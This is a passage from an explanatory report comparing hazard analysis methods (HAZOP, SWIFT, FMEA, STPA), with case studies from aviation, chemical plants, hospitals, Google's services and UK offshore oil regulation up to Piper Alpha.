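| Less flow | Dirt partly blocks a filter | The reactor gradually overheats | Flow meter |
| More flow | A control valve sticks open | The reaction slows, and unreacted chemicals build up | Low-temperature alarm |
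| Reverse flow | The pump stops while the pressure in the jacket is higher | The jacket loses its cooling water | Non-return valve |

To test the safeguard against "no flow", the team asks where the standby pump gets its power. If both pumps share a supply, a power failure would stop both, so the team might recommend a separate one. A team that asked only about the loss of cooling would miss the danger of "more flow". Extra cooling lets unreacted chemicals build up in the reactor, and they can all react at once when it warms up again.

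The other guide words that Teikari lists include "as well as", "part of" and "other than". With "as well as", the team might ask what would happen if air entered the pipe along with the water. With "other than", it might consider a maintenance worker connecting the wrong hose. The team can skip combinations that make no sense.

A HAZOP takes a lot of work. Sulaman and colleagues describe the usual team as five or six analysts with a leader, and Teikari expects a study to take several weeks. Engineers on a South Korean project adapted the method for software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. They replaced the guide words with longer questions, such as what would happen if a sensor reading fell below its minimum. Teikari reproduces 20 of these questions and 19 software modules. The team asked every question about every module, which makes 380 questions about a single hazard, a failure to order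 a shutdown when one was necessary.

In answering one of those questions, the team found that the software handled an impossible sensor reading correctly, but only after finishing all its other calculations. They judged that this didn't affect safety but made the system worse to operate, and suggested handling the reading earlier. HAZOP often produces findings like this, as the "operability" in its name implies. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that it also gives no guidance on which findings matter most. That avoids the faults of the RPN, but it can leave managers with a very long, unranked list.

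### SWIFT

The structured what-if technique, or SWIFT, is similar to HAZOP but quicker and looser. The team considers a whole subsystem or a stage of a procedure at once, instead of combining guide words with properties for every pipe. A leader prepares a short list of prompts, such as wrong time, wrong amount and wrong person, which team members use to form questions that begin "What if...?" or "How could...?" They record the causes, consequences and safeguards much as they would in a HAZOP, and often finish with a checklist to catch anything they missed.

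A team examining the payment agent from the earlier examples might take "the agent receives an invoice" as one stage. The prompt "wrong person" could lead someone to ask, "What if the invoice comes from a fraudster who has copied a real supplier's letterhead?" The team could cover every stage in a day or two. SWIFT suits procedures and organisations as well as machinery because it doesn't need a detailed engineering drawing. But it has fewer prompts, so its results depend more on what the participants happen to know, and two teams could easily produce different lists.

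### What the methods take for granted

FMEA requires parts whose possible failures someone can name. A valve, for example, can stick open, stick shut or leak. Teikari explains that engineers learn from experience and manufacturers' instructions how hardware fails, but generally don't know the failure modes of software. Software doesn't wear out. It runs its code as written, and that code may be wrong in countless ways. The Department of Defense excluded software from its 1980 procedure.

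Engineers later extended FMEA to software. In the collision-avoidance worksheet, 17 of the 21 rows list a software defect as a possible cause, which helps a manager decide which software to test most thoroughly. But "software defect" is much less informative than "worn seal", because a programmer can't tell from it what to look for.

FMEA also normally considers one failure at a time. The Department of Defense told analysts to treat each failure as the only one in the system, with exceptions for cases such as a hidden failure that a second one could turn into a disaster. This limit keeps the work manageable, because the 21 failures in the collision-avoidance worksheet alone form 210 possible pairs and 1,330 groups of three, and a real car has far more than 21 ways to fail. But analysts may then miss combinations of failures that are harmless separately and deadly together.

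Harm that arises when no part has failed is even harder to find with FMEA. In the design that Sulaman and colleagues describe, the collision-avoidance system resets itself if the driver responds to the warning in time. Suppose a driver responds by braking, but too gently. The system resets, and the car hits the one in front. The radar detected the other car, the estimator identified the danger, and the reset worked as designed. An FMEA analyst looks for crashes by asking what would happen if each part failed, and no part failed in this crash. The closest row in the worksheet covers the opposite problem, a system that keeps running when it should have stopped.

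A real car might avoid this crash by measuring how hard the driver brakes. An analyst could also make FMEA cover the crash by defining the system's function as "stop the car in time", so that any crash would count as a failure. But nothing in the list of failure conditions would prompt her to consider a driver who brakes too gently.

HAZOP would have a better chance here. Combining "less" with "brake pressure" leads fairly directly to a driver who doesn't press hard enough. But HAZOP needs a stated design intent, and the international standard for the method requires an "accurate and complete design representation". Heikkilä and colleagues explain that HAZOP also assumes a system working as intended will not cause an accident. If the design intent is "the system resets when the driver responds", the team will ask about a reset that comes early, late or never, but the driver who braked too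 gently crashed after the system reset on time.

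## How STPA questions each control action

The driver who braked too gently crashed even though nothing in the car had broken. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find dangers like this as well as the more familiar ones caused by broken parts.

An Airbus A320 once overran a runway, crashed and caught fire while all its equipment was working as designed. Airliners slow down after landing partly by reversing engine thrust. This would be very dangerous in the air, so the A320's software blocked the thrust reversers until it detected a landing. According to *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2017), the software required a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. But the runway was very wet, and the wheels slid over the water instead of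 spinning. The pilots could not override the software, which released the reversers nine seconds after touchdown.

More reliable parts would not have prevented this accident. The software followed its instructions exactly, and the instructions were wrong for that landing.

Leveson concludes that accidents come from inadequate control as well as from broken parts. Her theory, STAMP, describes a system in terms of controllers, which may be people, programs or organisations. A controller gives commands to a process, receives feedback about it, and is meant to keep it within limits, such as a maximum pressure in a reactor. A broken valve can push the pressure over the limit, but so can a badly specified program or an operator with an out-of-date reading. Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly enough to include insurance and government regulation, so an analyst can put a safety inspector in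 the same diagram as a valve.

### From losses to commands

The *STPA Handbook* sets out four steps. The analyst names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and writes loss scenarios to explain how those actions could happen. Engineers developed the method for physical systems such as aircraft, but *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to the risk of losing control of AI.

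The Handbook's main example is the wheel brakes of an airliner. The losses include deaths and damage to the aircraft, and one of the hazards is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. Leveson and Thomas suggest starting with no more than about seven to ten hazards and splitting them up later. They split this one by asking what somebody has to control to prevent it, and arrive at acceleration, steering and deceleration. The narrower hazards for deceleration include slowing down too little after landing and slowing down during take-off when the aircraft is already going too fast to stop safely.

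In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of the commands and feedback that pass between the people and machines in the system. The flight crew is at the top, an automatic brake control unit is below it, and the wheel brakes are at the bottom. Downward arrows represent commands. The crew can arm the unit, switch it off or bypass it by braking manually, and the unit can order the brakes to engage. Upward arrows represent feedback, such as wheel speeds and fault warnings.

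The analyst uses each controller's responsibilities to work out what feedback it needs. The control unit must brake automatically on landing, so it needs a signal that the aircraft has landed, such as the weight on the wheels. The diagram shows lines of authority rather than wiring, and an arrow does not mean that anyone obeys the command.

Drawing the diagram can expose a flaw before the questioning begins. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes a control structure with only four boxes, in which the engineers immediately noticed that one controller had to make decisions without enough feedback from another. Google's engineers more often draw how data moves between programs. Even a fairly simple one of these diagrams had 33 boxes, and it did not show which program controlled which.

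### Four questions about the brakes

The third step is to ask four questions about each command in the diagram. This table gives Leveson and Thomas's answers for the control unit's command to apply the brakes. The last column turns each unsafe action into a safety constraint.

| When would it be unsafe if the unit... | Unsafe control action | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| did not give the command? | The unit does not brake after landing, although the crew has armed it. | The unit must brake after landing whenever the crew has armed it. |
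| gave the command? | The unit brakes during a normal take-off. | The unit must not brake during a normal take-off. |
| | The unit brakes too weakly after landing. | The unit must brake with at least a set force after landing. |
| | The unit brakes unevenly after landing, so the aircraft turns. | The unit must not brake unevenly after landing. |
| gave it too early, too late or out of order? | The unit starts braking too long after touchdown. | The unit must start braking within a set number of seconds of touchdown. |
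| stopped it too soon or applied it too long? | The unit releases the brakes before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. | The unit must keep braking until the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. |

Leveson and Thomas leave the numbers blank for engineers to fill in later. STPA can show that the brakes need a time limit, but engineers need to know about tyres, runways and landing speeds to choose between one second and three.

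The analyst needs to state the context that makes each action unsafe. The unit exists to brake, and braking is unsafe only in particular situations, such as a normal take-off. "The unit brakes and causes a collision" would be a mistake, because it describes the result instead of the situation in which the designer should forbid braking.

The analyst records an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists. For example, if the brake control unit does nothing, the crew can brake manually, but they may not notice in time. The same questions apply to people. The crew might leave a faulty control unit on, or switch off a working one when they need it to prevent a skid.

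STPA also gives an analyst a good chance of finding the gentle-braking crash. The collision-avoidance system resets when the driver responds, so the analyst has to ask when a reset would be unsafe. One answer is that a reset is unsafe when the car is still approaching the vehicle in front too fast to stop in time, no matter how the driver has responded.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories "provably complete". This is plausible, because a controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command can only be wrong in itself, start at the wrong time or end at the wrong time. But the proof covers only the categories, so a team could fill in every row of the brake table without thinking of a landing that the pilots abandon just after touchdown, when they need to accelerate and braking could be disastrous.

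### Process models and bad feedback

The last step is to explain how each unsafe action could happen. Often the controller does something that would be right in a different situation. Leveson and Thomas call a controller's internal picture of what it controls its "process model". In software, this may be a few stored values, such as "aircraft on ground: no". For a pilot, it is her beliefs about the aircraft. The controller chooses its commands based on this picture and updates it from feedback.

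The A320's process model showed the aircraft as still flying, so the software blocked the thrust reversers, as it should in flight. The error was in how the software detected a landing, and an engineer who examined only how it decided to block the reversers would have missed it.

A controller's process model can be wrong even when the sensor readings are accurate. Suppose the brake control unit stops braking because its process model shows the aircraft as stationary. The wheels may have stopped turning for a moment while the aircraft was still sliding. The sensor correctly reported a wheel speed of zero, and the unit wrongly inferred that the aircraft had stopped.

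Late feedback can be just as dangerous. The control unit may filter noise from the wheel-speed signal, which delays it. Until the filtered signal arrives, the process model still shows the aircraft in the air, so the unit brakes too late.

Sometimes the necessary feedback doesn't exist. At the University of Graz, pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator, although the same pedals survived in real aircraft. A real aircraft dips its nose slightly when it comes to a stop. The simulator did not reproduce this movement, so pilots braked longer and harder than they needed to. Leveson and Thomas recommend changing the software so that pilots can tell when they have stopped, rather than fitting stronger pedals.

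The analyst also has to consider ordinary component failures, which can create a hazard even when the unit's commands are correct. A wiring error might stop a command from reaching the brakes, or a faulty hydraulic valve might apply them when the unit has given no command.

To cover security, the analyst asks how an attacker could bring about each problem, for example by faking the wheel-speed signal. STPA doesn't score probability, so a low score can't put such an attack at the bottom of the list, as one did in the FMEA of the collision-avoidance system.

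### Google's experience

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Sloss, 2024) describes how bad feedback caused a significant outage at Google in 2021. A program there monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used and reduced the quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. For one critical service, the program received a usage figure that was far too low, so it scheduled a cut that would leave the service without enough capacity. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but nobody received notice of the cut, and the program made it when the delay ended.

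Engineers had worked hard on the calculation that set the quotas but had paid less attention to its inputs. Falzone and Sloss report that Google's STPA analyses often find this imbalance. The outage also shows why it helps to define a hazard as a state. The dangerous quota cut was pending for weeks before it did any harm, so Google had plenty of time to prevent the loss if anyone had been looking for that state.

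Google began using STPA in 2020. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on a pilot study of the reliability of its services, which Falzone and Thomas published in 2021. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) reports Google's estimate that finding the pilot's defects at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

That is a good result for two part-time engineers, even if the true number was only one or two. But the figure is Google's own estimate of what would have happened. After an outage, it is easy to see that somebody should have fixed the defect behind it, but an engineer who found that defect beforehand, in a long list of possible problems, might have postponed the repair. The figure also doesn't show whether a HAZOP of the same services would have done as well.

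Google later used STPA on a design for showing road closures in Google Maps. *STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) explains that the system received lists of closures from an outside supplier, compared each list with the one before, and sent only the changes to the map. Suppose 25th Street first appears on Tuesday's list, but the order to mark it as closed never takes effect. On Wednesday the street is on both lists, so the system finds no change and sends nothing. Drivers will see 25th Street as open until the closure ends.

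Every component would have operated as designed. The system had no feedback about which closures the map showed, so it operated as if the map matched the last list. Klein and colleagues estimate that dealing with the flaw at the design stage took 26 engineer-hours, and that it would have taken months if they had discovered it after launch.

A HAZOP team could probably have found this flaw too, since "no" is a HAZOP guide word and a lost message is a fairly obvious problem. But STPA also required the engineers to ask what information the system had about the map, which led them directly to the missing feedback.

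### Does STPA find "unknown unknowns"?

Google says that STPA can find unknown unknowns, which it defines as "risks of which you are unaware and not actively seeking". Leveson and Thomas likewise argue that engineers can use it early in development to identify problems that were previously found only in operation. Klein and colleagues explain the claim more modestly, as guidance on where to look, which is easier to defend. The team that designed the road-closure system knew that messages could get lost, but had not considered what their own design would do after that happened.

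STPA can't supply facts that nobody on the team has. In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands while operators were warming it up with a liquid called ethylbenzene. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* explains that everyone believed ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst pellets in the reactor. Scientists had shown this for the original pellets, but the pellets' composition had changed over the years and nobody had repeated the tests. The reaction produced gas, and an automatic protection system then trapped it by closing an outlet to keep liquid out of the flare that burned off waste gas.

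An STPA team might well have asked when closing that outlet would be unsafe, and answered "when gas is building up in the reactor". It might also have noticed that the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect hotspots. But if asked whether the pellets could react, the team would probably have said no. Its best chance of catching that hazard would have been to include Shell's management in the diagram and ask how the people who planned the restart would learn about a change in the catalyst. The change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, though without an explosion.

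The method also doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) contrasts it with FMEA on this point. Leveson and Thomas have good reason to distrust such estimates, at least for new technology. They describe an aircraft battery whose manufacturer calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

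But a company with 300 scenarios and enough money to deal with 50 still has to choose. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking the scenarios by the losses they could lead to. That would put an almost impossible fatal accident ahead of a quite likely serious injury. Klein and colleagues plot possible fixes by effort and impact, which is more practical, but judging a fix's impact probably requires at least a rough idea of how often the problem would occur.

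The results also depend on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. A car rental company in Washington State installed an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on a ferry, the ferry's movement triggered the device, and the cars were stuck on board until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst who asked when disabling a car would be unsafe could have found this problem, but only if she had thought about ferries, and drawing the boundary around the car would not have encouraged her to do so.

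The diagram omits some dangers even within the boundary. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that a control structure does not usually show how close components are to each other or how a fire could spread. On an oil platform, those details could determine whether an accident destroys one pump or the whole platform.

Good diagrams take practice as well. Thomas (2012), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, described earlier use of STPA as ad hoc, with no formal structure. The Handbook now gives much more detailed instructions, but Google still found it very difficult to teach people to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop. Holthaus reports that most people who attended a later three-day workshop enjoyed it but did not try STPA on their own systems afterward. A regulator that made STPA compulsory would therefore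 need to consider who would carry it out.

A broader disagreement is about how much safety a designer can provide in advance. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020) contrasts Leveson with many people in resilience engineering, a field that studies how people cope when complex systems behave unexpectedly. On the blog's reading, Leveson expects the engineering design to ensure that the system is safe. If so, STPA could lead a company to rely too much on its constraints and too little on experienced operators. The Handbook does leave some room for operators' judgement, since it recognises that a pilot may need to disregard an instruction in order to prevent an accident.

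### Leveson's case against older methods

In 2026 Leveson restated her case against older methods, including HAZOP, arguing that they assume accidents begin with a component failure, or with a departure from normal operating conditions that leads to one. That assumption was more reasonable when machines contained few computers and people operated them directly. Most software-related losses now come from errors in the requirements, so the program does what its developers intended but the result is unsafe. Operators now spend more of their time supervising automation, and make mistakes because they are confused about what it is doing.

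The operators at Moerdijk increased the heat when the reactor was already too hot. They thought it was starting up too slowly, they had no display of how quickly the temperature was rising, and nobody had trained them to start up the plant. Someone reading "operator error" in a worksheet would not have known to provide the missing display or the training.

Leveson also examines the Dutch regulators, who had limited resources and expected companies to identify their own shortcomings. At annual inspections, the regulators checked that Shell had the right written procedures and made a few spot checks to see whether staff followed them. They either missed Shell's departures from its own safety management system or did not act on them. Any government that relies on companies to analyse their own risks could make the same mistake.

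Leveson relies mainly on a 2022 study of a fertiliser plant to compare STPA directly with HAZOP. Before the plant opened, an experienced HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed the need to shut off a gas supply valve when another part of the plant tripped. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team that didn't know about the fire then applied STPA, and identified both the causes and the necessary corrections with less than half the people and less than half the time.

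A defender of HAZOP could reasonably call this test unfair, because HAZOP had already missed something important at the plant before anyone tried STPA there. A fairer comparison would include plants where HAZOP had caught the crucial problem, to see how often STPA missed it. HAZOP has also changed since the 1960s, and the South Korean team that adapted it for reactor software asked about faulty sensor readings, which are a kind of bad feedback. Engineers who go through a plant pipe by pipe may also notice physical dangers that a diagram of commands leaves out.

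Whether STPA finds everything the older methods find, as *An STPA Primer* (2013) also claims, depends on the team. Analysts who know a lot about software but little about valves may still miss hazards involving valves.

Leveson calls HAZOP "very powerful" and accepts that very few scientific comparisons between it and STPA exist. She points out that many published comparisons match HAZOP experts against people who are new to STPA, which would make STPA look worse than it is.

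## How many hazards the methods find

Leveson and Thomas claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find and many more hazards. In one test of this claim, Sulaman and colleagues had different people analyse the collision-avoidance system from the earlier examples, some with FMEA and some with STPA, and compared their lists. They concluded that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results".

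The analysts found similar numbers of hazards with the two methods, 21 with FMEA and 22 with STPA, but the lists differed. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched 11 of the STPA hazards, because two of the STPA hazards were each broad enough to cover two FMEA ones. That left eight hazards found only with FMEA and 11 found only with STPA, for a total of 30 different hazards. The article's text gives the number unique to STPA as nine, but its table shows 11, and the percentages in its breakdown by type are only correct if the number is 11.

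A company that relied on either method alone would have missed some serious hazards. STPA missed two of the three failures that shared the highest risk priority number in the FMEA worksheet, both involving the switch between manual and automatic braking. FMEA missed the false signals that could make the car brake by itself for no reason.

STPA did better on causes. It identified several for most hazards, including lost and delayed signals, while the FMEA worksheet often listed little more than "software defect". But a doctoral student did the STPA and a consultant with about 25 years' experience in software testing did the FMEA, so we can't tell from the study whether the methods or the people made the difference. STPA may have helped the less experienced analyst keep up, or the two may have noticed different things.

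### Estimating what both analysts missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The same arithmetic, known as capture-recapture, gives a rough idea of how many hazards neither analyst found. STPA matched 13 of the 21 FMEA hazards, or 62%. If it also found 62% of all the hazards in the system, then its 22 hazards imply a total of about 36:

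21 × 22 ÷ 13 ≈ 36

On that estimate, both analysts missed about six hazards. Starting from the other list gives a higher figure. FMEA found half of the STPA hazards. If its 21 hazards were also half of all hazards, the total would be 42, and both analysts would have missed 12.

The estimated number of hazards depends on what counts as a match. One FMEA row concerns errors in the radar and camera, and one STPA hazard concerns wrong input from the object detection system, which consists mainly of the radar and camera. Sulaman and colleagues' table lists these as separate hazards, each found by only one method. Counting them as the same hazard would raise the number of matches from 13 to 14 and lower the estimate from 36 to 33.

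Even so, 36 is probably too low. The formula assumes that a hazard on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second list. But both analysts worked from the same description of the system, and a hazard that is obvious to one is usually obvious to the other. Suppose a system has 20 obvious hazards and 40 obscure ones, and two analysts each find all the obvious hazards plus four obscure ones that the other misses. Each list has 24 hazards, 20 of which are on both, so the formula gives a total of 29 instead of 60.

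On the other hand, methods that look for different things will overlap less, which pushes the estimate up somewhat. But the two analysts also shared a blind spot, since neither listed any hazard that Sulaman and colleagues classified as human error. The researchers suggest that the system may not involve much human input, which is a little odd because its next step depends on how the driver responds to a warning.

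The driver who brakes too gently is a good example. The analyst using STPA asked when the reset signal would be unsafe, but he rated the danger as negligible because he expected automatic braking to still prevent a collision. A reset after a gentle response could cancel that automatic braking.

### What the student teams found

Comparing whole teams on several systems reduces the influence of any one analyst. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three teams of seven. Each team analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each so that no method always had the best team or the easiest task. The methods were STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which starts from an accident and works backwards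 through the combinations of events that could cause it.

The students listed safety requirements for the software instead of hazards. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner then calculated each method's "recall" by dividing the number of requirements the students reported with that method by the total they reported with all three. Recall usually means the share of everything there is to find. The three methods' average scores add up to exactly 1, as shares of a combined list would. If the students reported 100 requirements for a system that needed 1,000, STPA could still score 0.443.

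| Method | Share of requirements reported | Average time | Share per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 116 minutes | 0.38% |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 94 minutes | 0.35% |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 88 minutes | 0.26% |

The last column divides the share by the time. STPA produced 36% more requirements than FMEA but took 23% longer, so it produced only about 10% more per minute. It produced about 45% more per minute than fault trees.

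The yield per minute probably understates STPA's advantage over FMEA. Sessions were limited to two hours, and the teams using STPA worked for almost all of that time, so they might have found more with extra time. The teams using FMEA stopped with 26 minutes left on average, presumably because they thought they had finished, so more time might not have helped them much.

Counting types of requirement, such as those dealing with missing input or wrong output, also shrinks STPA's lead. On average, STPA covered 70% of the types, FMEA 63% and fault trees 40%. Many of STPA's extra requirements were therefore of types that FMEA also found. They could still be valuable, since a brake needs more than one requirement about missing input, but the experiment did not grade requirements by importance.

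Abdulkhaleq and Wagner report a statistically significant difference between STPA and FMEA in the number of requirements (p = 0.021). This is encouraging for STPA, but it is based on only three team results per method. The students had received just two hours of training in each method, and most rated their experience of safety analysis as low, so the experiment is better evidence about what beginners do than about what an experienced FMEA team would miss.

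### HAZOP, functional analysis and a factory standard

The gap between STPA and HAZOP looks smaller. Heikkilä and colleagues had separate teams apply the two methods to a planned system of driverless vehicles that would move shipping containers around a port, on roads shared with trucks and pedestrians. The teams took a similar amount of time and found mostly similar scenarios. Many of the dangers involved commands that arrived late or in the wrong order, and both methods include prompts about timing. STPA was more helpful for identifying missing feedback and the conditions that make a command dangerous.

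This comparison is a useful check on Leveson's criticism of HAZOP, because the system contained a lot of software and automation, where STPA ought to do best. But Heikkilä and colleagues compared the results by judgement and did not publish counts. The teams were also small, one with two members and the other with three, and they exchanged some ideas while agreeing on the system's boundaries at the start, which may have made their lists more alike.

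Functional hazard analysis examines what would happen if each of a system's intended functions failed. In *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation*, Zikrullah, Kim and colleagues (2021) compared how this method and STPA work and what kinds of requirements they produce. They judged STPA the better choice for systems in which several software-heavy parts interact.

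Many of the earlier results in STPA's favour came from people with a stake in the method. Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA had carried out the previous comparisons with methods such as FMEA. One of those comparisons, on a procedure for aircraft changing altitude over the ocean, identified 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses. Those requirements may well be important, but someone who has spent years on a method will probably apply it with more skill and patience than they would a rival method. The result would be more convincing if critics of STPA had found them.

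The same caution applies to the study that comes closest to a comparison with an industry rulebook. *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety* (Peper, 2017), a thesis that Leveson co-supervised, followed an aerospace manufacturer as it introduced heavy automated vehicles and robots on its factory floor. One team used a method recommended in an American robot safety standard. The team listed every task and its hazards, scored each hazard for severity, exposure and how easily a worker could avoid it, and chose precautions according to the score. A few months later, a similar team applied STPA to the same equipment.

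The team using the standard's method found 500 hazards across 53 tasks. More than 70 of them had "unexpected movement" or something similar as their cause, and for one of these the team's solution was for workers to stand clear. Peper questions how anybody can stand clear of something that moves unexpectedly. The STPA team looked for reasons why a vehicle might hit someone and realised that a worker could switch off the safety scanners to get a job done, and that the next driver would have no way of knowing. The team discussed adding a warning light or sound.

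Administrative fixes, such as training and procedures, also made up a larger share under the standard's method (62%) than under STPA (29%). Changes that removed a hazard from the design made up 4% of fixes under the standard's method and 14% under STPA. These percentages favour STPA, but they don't show how many design changes each team proposed. The standard's team had 500 hazards to deal with, so it could have proposed more design changes than the STPA team and still had a lower percentage.

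Peper estimates that the standard's method took about 1,000 person-hours and STPA about 300, but the saving may be smaller. For the standard's method, about 12 people met for three eight-hour days, and two of them finished the work over the next two days. That comes to roughly 320 person-hours, so most of the 1,000 must have been spent outside those sessions. STPA was still easier to organise, because the facilitator could interview most of the experts one at a time instead of bringing them all together.

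### Whether separate teams agree

If two teams use the same method on the same system and list different hazards, then a difference found between methods may be due to the teams. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes the largest test of this. Seven teams from European companies, universities and public bodies analysed the same ammonia storage plant using their preferred methods, including HAZOP, SWIFT and checklists. Their scenarios differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events.

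That is reassuring about plants of this kind. The teams knew what to look for, because nearly every serious accident at an ammonia store begins with ammonia escaping from a tank, a pipe or a loading arm. They had also visited the site together and shared the answers to their questions.

The teams agreed much less about how likely the accidents were. For a break in the connection between a delivery truck and its unloading arm, the lowest estimate was about once in seven million years and the highest about once in 270 years, roughly a 25,000-fold difference. Part of the disagreement was about what to count. For one pipe, one team counted six metres and three others counted 200. One of those three also assumed that the pipe was in use for only five hours a year.

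The six teams that calculated frequencies largely agreed on how to rank the accidents by likelihood, and all of them put the rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely. The seventh team instead counted how many independent barriers had to fail before an accident could happen, and it put the same rupture among the most likely. A manager with money for one improvement might therefore have made opposite decisions depending on which team she hired. Lauridsen and colleagues reject the seventh team's ranking as a guide to risk, because a count of barriers doesn't measure how good each barrier is.

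Hospital teams have agreed less. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency, summarises a study in which separate groups carried out FMEAs of the same process and did not reach similar conclusions about the possible failures or their severity. A hospital process may be harder to analyse than an ammonia store because it involves more kinds of harm and depends more on what people do.

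Individuals within a team can disagree just as much. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre scored 34 possible failures separately before they met. For half of the failures, their scores for severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on a ten-point scale. The staff then agreed on final scores through discussion, but their agreement does not show whose estimates were most accurate.

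Some of these differences reflect what people know. *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy* compared physicists' scores with those of the therapists who deliver the treatment. The two groups gave significantly different detection scores to 44% of the failures. The physicists' scores were generally much higher, which on the usual scale means they thought the failures were harder to catch. Physicists had designed many of the department's checks, so they may have known better what those checks could miss, and averaging the two groups' scores would hide that.

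### Comparing the lists with real incidents

A list of hazards is more convincing if it includes the things that go wrong in practice. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, tested whether lists produced by failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) do so at two English hospitals. In 2009 a team at each hospital used FMEA to examine how staff prescribed, gave and monitored the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers then compared the teams' results with three years of incident reports.

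Of the 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were missed doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route, such as a tablet instead of an injection. The teams had overlooked missed doses, the most commonly reported problem, although nearly all the reports must have been in their organisation's database when they met.

A set list of questions might have prevented this. The hospital teams had to identify the failures that could occur at each step, but their procedure gave them no prompts. In a HAZOP, combining "no" with "dose" leads directly to a missed dose, and STPA's question about a command that is not given would do the same. The mistake is a reason to make the questioning more structured, and perhaps also to use a simple checklist of past incidents.

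The teams' scores also matched the reports poorly. They rated the severity of most failures between five and seven out of ten, but staff had recorded every matching incident as causing no harm or minor harm. The teams expected the most frequent failure to happen about once every three or four days, but staff had described it as rare. The teams may have been too pessimistic, or they may have considered the worst possible result while the reports described what usually happened. Hospital staff also don't report every mistake, so the teams could have been right about how often some occur.

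In heavy industry, most of the evidence about missed hazards comes from accident investigations, such as the one into the fertiliser plant fire that Leveson discusses. These investigations can't show how often a good HAZOP misses something important, because there is no accident to investigate when a team finds and fixes a hazard.

Acting on a hazard is sometimes harder than finding it. According to Leveson, BP's own audits and assessments had identified serious risks before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery, but managers did not act on them.

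A company may also never produce a list of hazards. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, staff in hospital care for children and adolescents proposed 19 topics for analysis over six months and completed eight. They dropped seven because participants did not have time. A thorough method that takes many hours could easily find fewer hazards across a hospital than a quick one that staff actually use.

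### The missing comparison with fixed rules

None of these studies compares the number of accidents at a company that asks hazard questions with the number at one that only follows a fixed rule. Even the factory standard in Peper's thesis required the team to look for hazards, although it then specified minimum precautions for each level of risk. The thesis also did not measure whether either team's recommendations reduced injuries.

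In the ammonia study, some teams relied on checklists or national standards to identify possible leaks, and they found the most important events just as the HAZOP users did. This is weak evidence that a good checklist may be nearly as useful as open questioning for a familiar type of plant, and much cheaper. But the teams combined several techniques, and their members were specialists who would probably have noticed a gap in the checklist, which an ordinary company that was only trying to comply might miss.

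Researchers could run a fair trial in hospitals by randomly assigning some to carry out their own hazard analysis of antibiotic treatment and others to follow a fixed checklist based on past incidents. The same independent observers could then count errors in both groups over the next year, because a hospital that has just discussed its mistakes may report more of them. A trial that relied on incident reports would need to be large, since Shebl and colleagues had only 22 relevant reports from three years at two hospitals. Direct observation would pick up far more errors. At refineries, researchers would have to count small leaks or failed safety tests and assume that a plant with fewer of those is also less likely to explode.

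## UK offshore safety cases and their results

The British offshore oil industry has come closest to a real trial comparing fixed rules with compulsory hazard analysis. Until 1988, companies worked mainly under detailed regulations. After a disaster that year, the government made them analyse the hazards of each installation and convince a regulator that they had controlled those hazards. Records of oil and gas leaks go back to 1992, so researchers can count leaks instead of explosions, which are rarer.

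### Piper Alpha

When Britain began licensing North Sea exploration in 1964, it had no offshore safety law. *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) describes how the government copied its licences from onshore ones dating from the 1930s and told companies to follow an oil industry code of practice. In December 1965 the drilling rig Sea Gem sank, killing 13 people. The inquiry recommended detailed rules backed by penalties, but warned that the industry was so large and complex that generalisations could be dangerous.

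Officials then issued the rules as eleven sets of regulations between 1972 and 1980. The last set covered controlling the pressure in wells, and by then companies were already producing oil from some of the largest fields.

In 1977 the government also gave offshore employers a general duty to protect workers so far as was reasonably practicable. The Department of Energy enforced both this duty and the detailed rules while issuing drilling licences, which gave it a possible conflict of interest.

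On 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform restarted a pump that other workers had not finished repairing. The platform had a permit system to prevent this, but the two shifts had not communicated properly. Gas escaped and exploded, disabling emergency systems, including fire control. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into shared pipelines, which fed the fire. The accident killed 167 people.

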